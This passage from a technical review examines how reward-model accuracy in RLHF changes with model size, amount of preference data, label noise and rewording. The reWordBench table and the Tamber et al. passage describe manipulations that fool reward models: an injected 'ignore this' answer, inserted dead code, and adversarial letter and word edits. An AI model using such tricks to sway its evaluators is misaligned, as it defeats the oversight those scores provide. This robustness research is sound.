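Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put size and data into a single formula. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose the more helpful of two answers. Other conversations, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers, went into a separate dataset. The team trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy followed a more regular pattern on the helpfulness data alone than on the mixture, and for these data the team found that

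accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴)),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The constant 0.72 is thus the predicted accuracy of a model with 100 billion parameters after 80,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in their appendices they write that log(64) is about 4.2, which is true of the natural logarithm.

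For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20,000 comparisons, P is a hundredth of 10¹¹. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.61, so the size term is −0.032. D is a quarter of 80,000, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39, so the data term is −0.021. The predicted accuracy is 0.72 − 0.032 − 0.021, or 66.7%. The same calculation gives the predicted accuracy for the other three combinations.

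| | 20,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons | Data gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 68.8% | 2.1 points |
| 10 billion parameters | 68.3% | 70.4% | 2.1 points |
| Size gain | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | |

The gain from size is the same in both columns, so the interaction is zero. It would be zero for any inputs, because the formula adds separate terms for size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining does. Fitting a sum of logarithms assumes that size and data do not interact, so the result is not evidence that they don't.

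The team calls the sum's fit to the seven curves rough and gives no measure of the error, so the fit could miss an interaction of about a point between model size and the number of comparisons. A large interaction is less likely, because if the larger models had made much better use of extra comparisons, their curves would have climbed more steeply than those of the small models, and no sum of this kind could have matched all seven.

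The data behind the formula come from learning curves, which record accuracy at intervals during a single pass, so D counts updates as well as comparisons. The learning rate was constant, which avoids the scheduling problem that Hoffmann and colleagues identified in earlier pretraining work. If larger models had a worse shortage of either updates or comparisons, their curves would have been steeper in the same way, so the formula's rough fit is weak evidence against both shortages.

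Label noise may also have held these models back. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. If both groups judged alike apart from chance, the reasoning applied earlier to Quan's annotators would put the label ceiling between 63 and 75.5%. The formula gives a 52-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 71.5% after 80,000 comparisons and would pass 75.5% at about 1.1 million, so the straight line would eventually have to bend. This ceiling estimate is shaky, though, because the researchers judged only about 320 pairs, and the reward models were several points less accurate on those pairs than on the full test set.

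The pattern did not hold when Bai and colleagues trained the same seven models on OpenAI's summarization data. The curves changed fairly sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, which made simple predictions difficult. The team tentatively suggested that this happened because a model with about 6 billion parameters had generated the data. A much smaller reward model might miss differences between two summaries that are plain to an annotator. Its size would then limit its performance, and more comparisons would help it little, while a larger model could keep learning from them.

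If that is right, the summarization data do show a positive interaction between model size and data, but it appears at a threshold size because models below it cannot use the data. Quan's smallest model was probably near or above such a threshold, so the break is poor evidence that a 14-billion-parameter model lacks data that a 1.8-billion-parameter model doesn't need.

### Why size mattered more for summaries

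The table compares the averages, including those for Quan's single reward models from the previous section. The last column gives the factor by which a developer would have to enlarge the model to match the effect of doubling the data. For the helpfulness data, this factor does not depend on the base of the logarithm.

| Measurement | Largest training set | Parameters | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of parameters | Enlargement that matches twice the data |
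|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 64,000 comparisons | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 times |
| Nakano and colleagues, web answers | 16,000 comparisons | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 23 times |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | about 91,000 comparisons | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.04 points | 0.49 points | 4.4 times |
| Quan, Chinese dialogues | 21,680 dialogues | 1.8 to 14 billion | about 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 times |

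The gains from model size vary by more than chance can explain. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, the difference between two accuracies near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points if their errors are independent. Dividing by the nearly eight doublings in WebGPT gives a standard error of 0.2 points per doubling, while the two OpenAI results differ by 1.4 points per doubling.

The range of model sizes probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's summarization models ran from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which Anthropic's team later saw the jump on the same data. OpenAI's average gain of 1.8 points per doubling could therefore combine one large jump with modest gains at smaller and larger sizes. The two companies started from different language models, so the jump may have come at different sizes. WebGPT's smallest reward model had 760 million parameters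 and may already have been past most of the jump. Its largest had 175 billion, a size at which another doubling may add little.

The tasks also require different judgments. To judge a summary, a reward model has to understand the post and detect what the summary left out or got wrong. WebGPT's answers came with supporting quotations, and OpenAI instructed annotators to check whether each claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, without doing their own research. A larger model's additional factual knowledge may have helped less with WebGPT because much of the relevant evidence was already in the text. This is a conjecture, and nobody has tested it by removing the references and retraining the reward models.

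WebGPT had the smallest of the three OpenAI and Anthropic training sets and gained the most from doubling it, as one would expect if returns diminish. Quan's results do not fit this pattern, because they show a much smaller gain from a dataset of similar size.

Label noise is less help than it may seem in explaining the order. Suppose that a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, at random. A model that is right with probability a then matches the labels with probability

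e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a true gain of one point is measured as 0.6 points, whether it came from model size or from data. Noisy test labels therefore shrink both columns of the table by the same factor and cannot change which is larger. Noise in the training labels could, because averaging it out takes more comparisons, and adding parameters does not replace them.

Later results are just as mixed. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two published families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. It also reports that reward models that reason in writing before they judge gained more from the same training at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), policies guided by a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better at mathematics and programming than those guided by a 9-billion-parameter one,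 but worse on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese. The paper suggests this happened because the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference data.

### Practice on forum votes

The best early evidence that larger reward models can benefit from additional data that smaller ones could not use comes from a different kind of experiment, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues added a stage, which they call preference model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on the target comparisons. In this stage, the model learned from millions of pairs freely available online, drawn from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism.

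They then trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 500 or 5,000 pairs from the target tasks. The tasks drew on OpenAI's summarization data, the HellaSwag common-sense test, and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 pairs, the extra stage improved accuracy significantly for models above roughly 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

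Askell and colleagues also got better results when they turned each ranked pair of forum texts into two easier comparisons than when they pretrained on the rankings directly. The model had to score the better text higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and the reverse for the worse text. On average, this raised accuracy by 5 points at 500 target pairs and 2 points at 5,000. They think a model that has learned one community's ranking has to unlearn part of it before it can learn another.

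The results at 500 pairs do resemble what Quan describes. Models above a billion parameters had ability that 500 pairs did not bring out. More preference data brought out some of it, while small models had no comparable unused ability. Askell and colleagues wrote only that the effect "seems to grow with model size".

Three things limit how far this carries over to Quan's models. The forum pairs differed in kind from the target pairs, so the gain includes any general skill at comparing texts that the models picked up. The extra stage also added many updates, while 500 pairs provide very few, so a shortage of training steps could account for some of the benefit. Most importantly, the benefit had already shrunk at 5,000 pairs. Quan's dataset was several times larger, and at that size the large models' extra need for data may have mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues later scaled preference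 pretraining to 15 million pairs.

Preference pretraining also complicates Anthropic's accuracy formula, because Bai and colleagues applied it to all their reward models, and D counts only the human comparisons that came afterwards. If preference pretraining helps large models most when those comparisons are scarce, it raises the left end of their learning curves and makes them flatter. This could remove an interaction between model size and data that would otherwise exist. Quan's reward models did not have this stage, so the roughly additive pattern at Anthropic is weaker evidence about them than it appears.

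### Fourteen batches at Meta

Meta collected far more comparisons than OpenAI or Anthropic. For *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the language models of that name, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better the chosen one was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356. The 14 batches totaled 1,418,091 comparisons, about 65 times the number of dialogues in Quan's dataset and almost exactly eight doublings of the first batch.

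As the batches arrived, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on all the comparisons collected so far. The Llama 2 family runs from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate for a similar volume of data, and accuracy had "not yet plateaued" when the models were trained on all the available comparisons. Meta took this as a sign that more annotation would bring further improvement. It published the curves as a graph without fitted slopes, so they are not in the table above.

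If the curves were still rising after more than a million comparisons, label noise had not yet stopped progress, and a developer with 20,000 has good reason to collect more. However, the comparisons also changed as their number grew. Meta retrained its chatbot as the reward models improved and used the newer versions to write the answers for the next batch. Prompts became harder and dialogues longer. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on a newer chatbot's answers if it has not trained on any of them. Later batches therefore gave the reward model newer answers as well as more examples, so the curves would overstate the benefit of quantity on a test set that includes recent answers.

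A second change worked in the opposite direction. As the chatbot improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers of similar quality, and the share of pairs in the weakest category rose sharply. Such pairs are hard for any judge. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs in the strongest category, 67.5% and 60.9% in the middle two, and 54.7% in the weakest. If the weakest category grew from a quarter of a test set to half, with the other three sharing the rest equally, the same model's accuracy would fall from about 66% to 62%. That drop is larger than the gain from three doublings of data in OpenAI's summarization project. Even if Meta used one fixed test set throughout, near-ties made up a growing share of the training data, and the model learned less from each of them than from a clearer pair.

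The reward models at the left of the graph were also very likely limited by too few training steps. Meta trained for one epoch, because longer runs had overfitted in earlier experiments, and each update used 512 pairs. One pass over the first batch of preference data therefore took about 11 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first five. Meta also mixed in public datasets, which would have added some updates. The 70-billion-parameter model trained at half the learning rate of the others, so such a short run would have handicapped it the most.

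Of the early measurements, Meta's were the best suited to testing Quan's explanation, because they covered several model sizes and a 255-fold range of data. But Meta's conclusion is about the slope of the curves, not whether the gap between the smallest and largest models widened as batches were added. Even a widening gap would be ambiguous, because each batch brought extra updates as well as extra data, and the largest model had the most to gain from those updates.

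## Four public datasets, enlarged step by step and deliberately mislabelled

Meta's results did not show whether larger reward models gain more than smaller ones from extra comparisons. Shen and colleagues measured this on four public datasets in 2024 and found that the larger models gained less, the opposite of what Quan's explanation predicts.

The datasets range from about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In UltraFeedback, language models both wrote and ranked the answers. LMSYS holds votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and SafeRLHF, from Peking University, concentrates on safety. The team trained reward models on growing shares of each dataset, starting from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion). Meta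 had already trained the chat version with RLHF.

### A narrowing gap

On every dataset, the 7B models gained less accuracy from each doubling of the data than the smaller models. Gains were highest on SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model.

If the smallest model was at the top of that range and a 7B model at the bottom, and the percentages are percentage points, the 7B model's lead would shrink by 2.3 points each time the dataset doubled. That would be a negative size-data interaction, whereas Quan's suggestion requires a positive one. Quan's own comparison with a sixth of the data gave an interaction of about zero.

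Shen and colleagues also plotted each model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the full dataset. The curves were flatter for larger models, which got close to their final accuracy with a small part of the data. This is also evidence against a shortage of training steps, because a 7B model that was learning too slowly, as Quan's 14B model may have been, would still have been improving as the dataset grew.

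A larger model may gain less because it starts higher. If pretraining has already taught it most of what makes an answer good, a few thousand pairs are enough to turn that knowledge into a score, and later pairs add little. A smaller model needs more pairs to reach the same point. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger language models need fewer examples to reach a given loss. It also fits another experiment by Shen and colleagues, who trained only on pairs whose two answers clearly differed. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, often did better when trained on these pairs than on a random sample of the same size, apparently because it needed obvious contrasts to learn from. Models with a billion or more parameters did about equally well with either.

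The label ceiling could also narrow the gap, because a model close to it has little accuracy left to gain. But the larger models gained less even on SafeRLHF, where every model was still gaining at least 2.4% per doubling, so none can have been very close to the ceiling.

Alternatively, the 7B models may have already learned the preferences in the pairs from earlier training. This is plausible for the chat model on HH-RLHF, since Meta had used part of that dataset to train it. But Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern on datasets released after the chat model, and in the base model, which had no RLHF training.

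The three sizes come from three model families with different pretraining, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to better pretraining.

### The same comparison on newer models

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by taking all its model sizes from one family, Qwen 2.5. Its reward models predict individual users' preferences by combining several learned scores, weighted differently for each user. The team trained the models on PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 users from many countries, after adding labels from language models that played the users. Larger models did better, but performance across sizes converged as the training data grew.

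This agrees with Shen and colleagues, although synthetic labels may be easier to predict than human ones. If all the models were approaching the best possible score, that alone would have made them converge.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) tests this indirectly. It adds a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, which should help most when a model has too many parameters for its data. On one public dataset, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.3 points for a model with 70 million parameters, 0.9 for one with 1 billion and 1.0 for one with 3 billion. On another, the gains were 1.3, 1.1 and 0.8 points. If larger models were especially short of data, the gains should have risen with size.

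The best contrary evidence comes from the reasoning reward models in *RM-R1*, whose relative improvement from training grew roughly linearly between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training took these models from no data to a full dataset, so the result is a kind of positive interaction between model size and data. But it covers only two amounts of data, one of them zero, and a larger model may benefit more from learning how to reason through a comparison than from the comparisons themselves.

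*Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that accuracy rose with more data and, separately, with model size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These results don't show whether the two effects interact.

More data can stop helping small models too. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters had an average accuracy of 60.4% when trained on 10% of the dataset, 63.1% on 20%, 65.6% on 40%, and slightly lower on 50%.

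### Ten thousand pairs against 140,000

These results are all for test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, a public benchmark with separate categories for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. More training data often did not improve performance on RewardBench and sometimes made it worse.

The choice of dataset mattered more. At every amount of data, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The best dataset for each category was mostly the same across model sizes, and SafeRLHF's advantage was greater with smaller models.

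The number of pairs therefore does not fully measure how much data a reward model has, because it leaves out how relevant the pairs are to the test and how much they repeat one another. On HH-RLHF, models reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10 to 25% of the pairs, while on SafeRLHF they needed at least half. SafeRLHF is about the same size as LMSYS, so its size alone does not explain the higher share.

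The relevance of the added data also affects how to interpret an interaction between model size and data. If a large reward model lacks safety comparisons, adding 100,000 pairs about cooking and homework would barely change its accuracy on safety, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it has enough data. The narrowing gap on the four datasets shows that larger models needed fewer additional pairs of the same kind, but they could still have lacked pairs of another kind.

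Removing pairs can even help. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on three of the same datasets and a fourth, HelpSteer2. They trained policies directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. One method dropped a pair if most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. This raised the average score of the policy's answers on all four datasets, from 6.32 to 8.48 on SafeRLHF but only from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback. The scores came from another reward model, which may favour the same kinds of answers as those six. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise found that pooling nearly all the popular public datasets did not beat a curated mixture.

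### Reversing 30% of the labels

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows the fraction of its original accuracy that each model kept with 30% of the labels reversed.

| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
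| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

The researchers call the datasets extremely noise invariant, which is too generous because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's original accuracy was 70%, a model that had learned nothing would still keep 71% of that accuracy. A model that kept 95% would score 66.5%, a modest loss, but one that kept 78.9% would score 55%, barely better than guessing.

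Still, most of the models coped well with a lot of wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a formula that explains why. If answer A wins with probability p before the swaps, and a fraction ε of labels are then reversed at random, A wins in the altered data with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

With ε at 0.3, every probability moves 60% of the way toward one half, but none crosses it.

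| Probability that A wins, original labels | With 30% reversed | Score difference, original labels | With 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A reward model that learned the altered probabilities perfectly would rank every pair as before, so its accuracy would not change, but its scores would be much closer together. Shen and colleagues observed this narrowing at every model size. It happened sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, which suggests that those datasets were already noisier.

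The models' confidence also matched their accuracy better. For UltraFeedback, the average mismatch fell from 0.183 to 0.086. A smaller mismatch doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would have no mismatch.

### What noise costs in pairs

Real models learn from a limited number of pairs, so they do lose some accuracy. Reversing 30% of the labels leaves 40% of the original signal, while individual labels remain at least as random as before. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a policy trained with a noise-corrected loss. It is proportional to

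(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters in a simplified model and n is the number of pairs. Keeping the bound unchanged at ε = 0.3 takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives a different bound that depends on the noise in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor.

By this calculation, reversing 30% of the labels does about as much harm as discarding 84% of the pairs. This roughly fits the table: on HH-RLHF, 10 to 25% of the pairs were enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy, and three of the four models kept 89 to 93% of theirs after the swaps. If 15% of Quan's labels were wrong, the 21,680 dialogues would be worth about half as many with clean labels. A dataset that looks large enough can therefore be too small for a model if its labels are noisy.

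The 7B base model is the exception, losing far more than the others on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. This could be because larger models fit individual wrong labels more easily, in which case noise could be one reason why size helps so little. But the chat model is the same size and lost the least of all on HH-RLHF. The table has no error bars, and two poor training runs would be enough to produce the base model's low figures.

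### The noise test on newer models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test on HH-RLHF with DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using several random seeds and leaving the test labels unchanged. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points but changed its choice on 11% of test pairs, which means about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

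The average score difference between winner and loser shrank much faster than accuracy. DeBERTa's halved when Wu reversed 16% of the labels, and Gemma's at 33%. Gemma, the larger model, was thus more robust, unlike the 7B base model in the earlier study, though it also differs from DeBERTa in architecture. The benefit of best-of-N sampling also fell as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%.

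Two other studies give similar results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with random ones, and RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Random labels are right about half the time, so this is roughly like reversing a quarter of the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model drops to chance when half the labels are reversed, and attributes this to the training objective. But at that rate the labels contain no information about which answer is better, so no objective could recover it from them.

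Random swaps do less damage than some real errors. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the models lost nearly everything they had learned, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences hurt them much less. This is an extreme test, because annotators who can't tell two answers apart will still pick the better one about half the time.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used more realistic noise. It drew labels from the Bradley-Terry rule, so most errors fell on close pairs, and this changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The benefit of more pairs still followed the same curve as with clean labels, but less tightly, and the paper suggests that more pairs are needed for the noise to average out. Errors on close pairs therefore seem tolerable if they occur in both directions, but not if they consistently favor the worse answer.

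### Wrong labels in the test set

Errors in the test labels lower the label ceiling and shrink the measured gains from both larger models and more training data. Adding training data cannot make up for these errors.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for such errors in benchmarks including RewardBench. They gave the questions to 114 models and flagged each question on which more capable models were less likely to agree with the official answer. Strong language models then judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

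The problem is much worse in some categories than in others. Land and Bikel flagged 26 of 280 questions in RewardBench's chat category but only 4 of 1,346 in reasoning. In the hardest chat category of another benchmark, RM-Bench, they flagged 112 of 360. If all 112 labels were wrong and models' mistakes were unrelated to the labelling errors, a model whose true accuracy rose by one point would score less than 0.4 points higher.

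The effect on comparisons of model size can be worse than that, because these errors are concentrated on questions where better models tend to choose the other answer. A larger reward model that has learned to recognize the better answer loses points on these questions, so its measured advantage over a smaller model shrinks even if it had enough training data.

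## Agreement with other judges and stability under rewording

Preference accuracy is only as reliable as the test labels, so several teams have checked reward models in other ways. Some compare the reward model's choices with those of a second judge, usually another language model. Others change the text and test whether the reward model's choice changes when, and only when, it should. Larger reward models often do better on these measures, but the gains can shrink, much like the 70% plateau Quan described.

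### Three model sizes and GPT-3.5

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated OpenAI's work on summaries with openly available models. They trained Pythia reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each for one pass over 92,858 comparisons, and ran everything with four random seeds. To check that the models had not just overfitted the dataset's labels, they had GPT-3.5 judge the summaries too.

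| Measure | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | Gain per doubling, 1B to 2.8B | Gain per doubling, 2.8B to 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Reddit posts | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Accuracy, news articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 37% | 72.6% | 76.7% | 24 points | 3.2 points |

Huang and colleagues describe the 1B model's agreement as "close to 0.4", but the gap they report between it and the next model implies 37.3%. They conclude that the gains from size gradually shrink, perhaps because the larger models already do well.

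Most of that slowdown comes from the 1B model's low starting point. It agrees with GPT-3.5 only 37% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It therefore tends to choose the opposite answer from GPT-3.5, even though it matches human labels 62.8% of the time. Any model that agreed with GPT-3.5 at least as often as chance would have gained at least 13 points over it. The last step looks small next to that jump, but its gain of 3.2 points per doubling is twice the gain in accuracy between the same two models.

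The 1B model's results also limit how high agreement with GPT-3.5 should go. If both of its figures come from the same pairs, it matched the human label but not GPT-3.5's choice on at least 25.5% of them (62.8 minus 37.3), so GPT-3.5 and the human labels agree on at most 74.5%. A reward model that matched every human label would therefore agree with GPT-3.5 at most 74.5% of the time, and the 6.9B model is already above that. The limit could be higher for a model trained on unlimited data, because it would learn the majority view rather than individual labels, and GPT-3.5 may be closer to the majority. Even so, agreement with a judge whose preferences differ from the annotators' has to level off somewhere, however many human comparisons the model is trained on.

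Noise in GPT-3.5's verdicts could also hide progress, as errors in test labels do. For example, if 20% of the verdicts were randomly reversed, the measured agreement rates of 72.6% and 76.7% would correspond to 87.7% and 94.5% agreement with the verdicts before reversal. Disagreement would then have fallen by more than half in the last step rather than levelling off.

The accuracy figures are better evidence of a real slowdown. On Reddit posts, the standard deviation across the four seeds was 0.2 to 0.4 points, far less than the difference between the two steps. On news articles it was as high as 1.3 points, so the slowdown there is less certain. But all three sizes trained on the same comparisons with the same learning rate for about 1,450 updates, so the slowdown could come from too few comparisons, too few updates or a learning rate poorly suited to the largest model.

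Some of it probably comes from the labels. Huang and colleagues break accuracy down by the annotators' ratings, which run from 1 to 9. They interpret higher ratings as greater confidence and are puzzled that accuracy is high at 1 as well as at 9. There is no 5 in their results, so the scale more likely runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. Going from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters raised accuracy by 10.2 and 7.1 points at the two ends of the scale, but by only 0.9 and 1.8 points at 4 and 6, where, on this reading, annotators barely had a preference. Accuracy on those near-ties stayed below 59% at every size. More pairs of the same kind would not help much there if annotators are almost evenly split.

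### Similar prompts, different answers

A reward model can match most labels even if its scores depend little on the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who are not the team that enlarged the four public datasets, built tests for this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They searched existing datasets for pairs of prompts with similar wording but different meanings, and took the answer people preferred for each prompt. In one pair, the first prompt is about the primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second is about those in additive models (red, green and blue). In the first test, the reward model is given one prompt and has to score that prompt's answer above the other prompt's answer. In the second, it is given one answer and has to score it higher with its own prompt than with the other.

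The tests cover question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. The team trained a separate 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model for each task.

| Reward model or judge | Choosing the answer | Choosing the prompt | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, one task | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| Standard training, all four tasks pooled | 53.0% | 48.8% | 75.3% |
| Contrast examples added | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
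| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | |

The human figures come from three of the paper's authors, who voted on 100 examples, so they could be off by several points. The gap of about 30 points is much larger than that.

In an ordinary preference pair, both answers respond to the same prompt, and the model can often pick the better one from general signs of quality. In the contrast tests, each answer is a good response to some prompt, but only one fits the prompt given. A model that ignored the prompt would choose correctly half the time, and the standard reward models did roughly as well.

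Pooling the four datasets gave the model more pairs but did not help. Adding contrast-format examples built from the training data closed 36% of the gap between the model and people on the first test and 42% on the second. The models had therefore been short of a particular kind of example. This is a form of data limitation, but even unlimited ordinary pairs would fix it only to the extent that the preferred answer in those pairs depends on the prompt. Preference accuracy rose by just one point, so it would hardly have shown the improvement.

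The contrast results all come from one model size. Shen, Chen and colleagues compared several sizes by making small changes to the answers, such as altered spellings and synonyms, chosen to make the reward model reverse its judgment. Every model became less accurate as the changes accumulated. LLaMA (7 billion parameters) held up best, followed by GPT-J (6 billion), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and the smallest GPT-2 (0.1 billion). The order matches their size, but LLaMA and GPT-J are almost equally large, so better pretraining probably explains much of the difference between those two. The team did not vary the amount of preference data, and a ranking does not show whether the benefit of size was shrinking.

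### Rewording at 3 to 70 billion parameters

Later tests cast doubt on whether size solves the problem. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. They tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that small and large ones lost similar amounts of accuracy. Paraphrasing the prompt and answers lowered accuracy by 14 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 8 points for one with 20 billion, and 15 points for one with 27 billion.

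The test included both a smaller and a larger model from two families, GRM and Skywork-Critic. GRM scores each answer separately, whereas Skywork-Critic compares both answers and selects the better one, so the order of the answers can affect only Skywork-Critic. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | GRM, 3B | GRM, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
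| One word deleted from the prompt and from each answer | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A letter replaced in 30% of words | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Better answer pasted before the prompt, with a request to ignore it | 28 | 34 | 13 | 14 |
| Layouts of the right and wrong mathematics answers swapped | 13 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Program shortened without changing what it does | 8 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| The other answer's code added where it never runs | 49 | 46 | 35 | 49 |

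The 70-billion-parameter model handled typing errors and shortened programs better, but did no better on most of the other changes. The mathematics result arises because every correct solution in RewardBench puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a model can score well by recognizing the box. Adding test or training pairs with the same pattern would reward the same shortcut.

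Deliberate edits do even more damage. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on two public preference datasets, then searched for small changes that would make it score a rejected answer above the better one. Swapping, deleting and repeating letters and words achieved this for 93.3% of the rejected answers. They tested only one model size, so the result does not show whether a larger model would resist better. WorldPM's losses on adversarial tests kept falling with both model size and data, so at least some weaknesses shrink as each increases.

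In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested reward models with up to 685 billion parameters. For each of 1,097 tasks, they collected four answers in different styles, wrote one prompt for each style, and reworded every prompt twice. A reward model counts as stable on a prompt only if it ranks the four answers in the same order under all three wordings. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so a model that ranked them at random would almost never pass.

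Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters was the most accurate of the dedicated reward models, choosing the right answer in 70.0% of pairs, and its ranking was stable 58% of the time. Zhou and Li also asked general-purpose chatbots to write out a ranking. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 58.2% accurate and stable only 1.6% of the time. A newer Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reached 69.8% accuracy and 16.3% stability, and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 67.8% and 10.1%. The larger chatbots therefore nearly matched the small reward model in accuracy but were far less stable. These chatbots had no preference training for the task, so their instability is not evidence about whether a large reward model has enough training pairs. Zhou and Li attribute the instability to the scoring method as well as limited capacity.

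### What the extra examples are used for

If rewording exposes a shortage of data, adding reworded examples should help, and it does to some extent. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on the ratings in HelpSteer2, and had a language model paraphrase every answer. They used the paraphrases in two ways. The first treated them as additional training examples with the same ratings. The second added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. With s as the human rating, r(y) as the model's score for the answer and r(y′) as its score for the paraphrase, the loss was

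(r(y) − s)² + 10 (r(y) − r(y′))².

On ordinary chat questions, the changes in reWordBench lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points, from 93.6% to 78.3%. Adding paraphrases as extra examples reduced this drop to 12.2 points, and using the same paraphrases with the penalty reduced it to 7.9. The penalty lowered accuracy on unchanged text to 90.5% but raised it on changed text to 82.6%. Since both methods used the same text, a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference between them, which arises because the standard loss does not require two versions of an answer to get similar scores.

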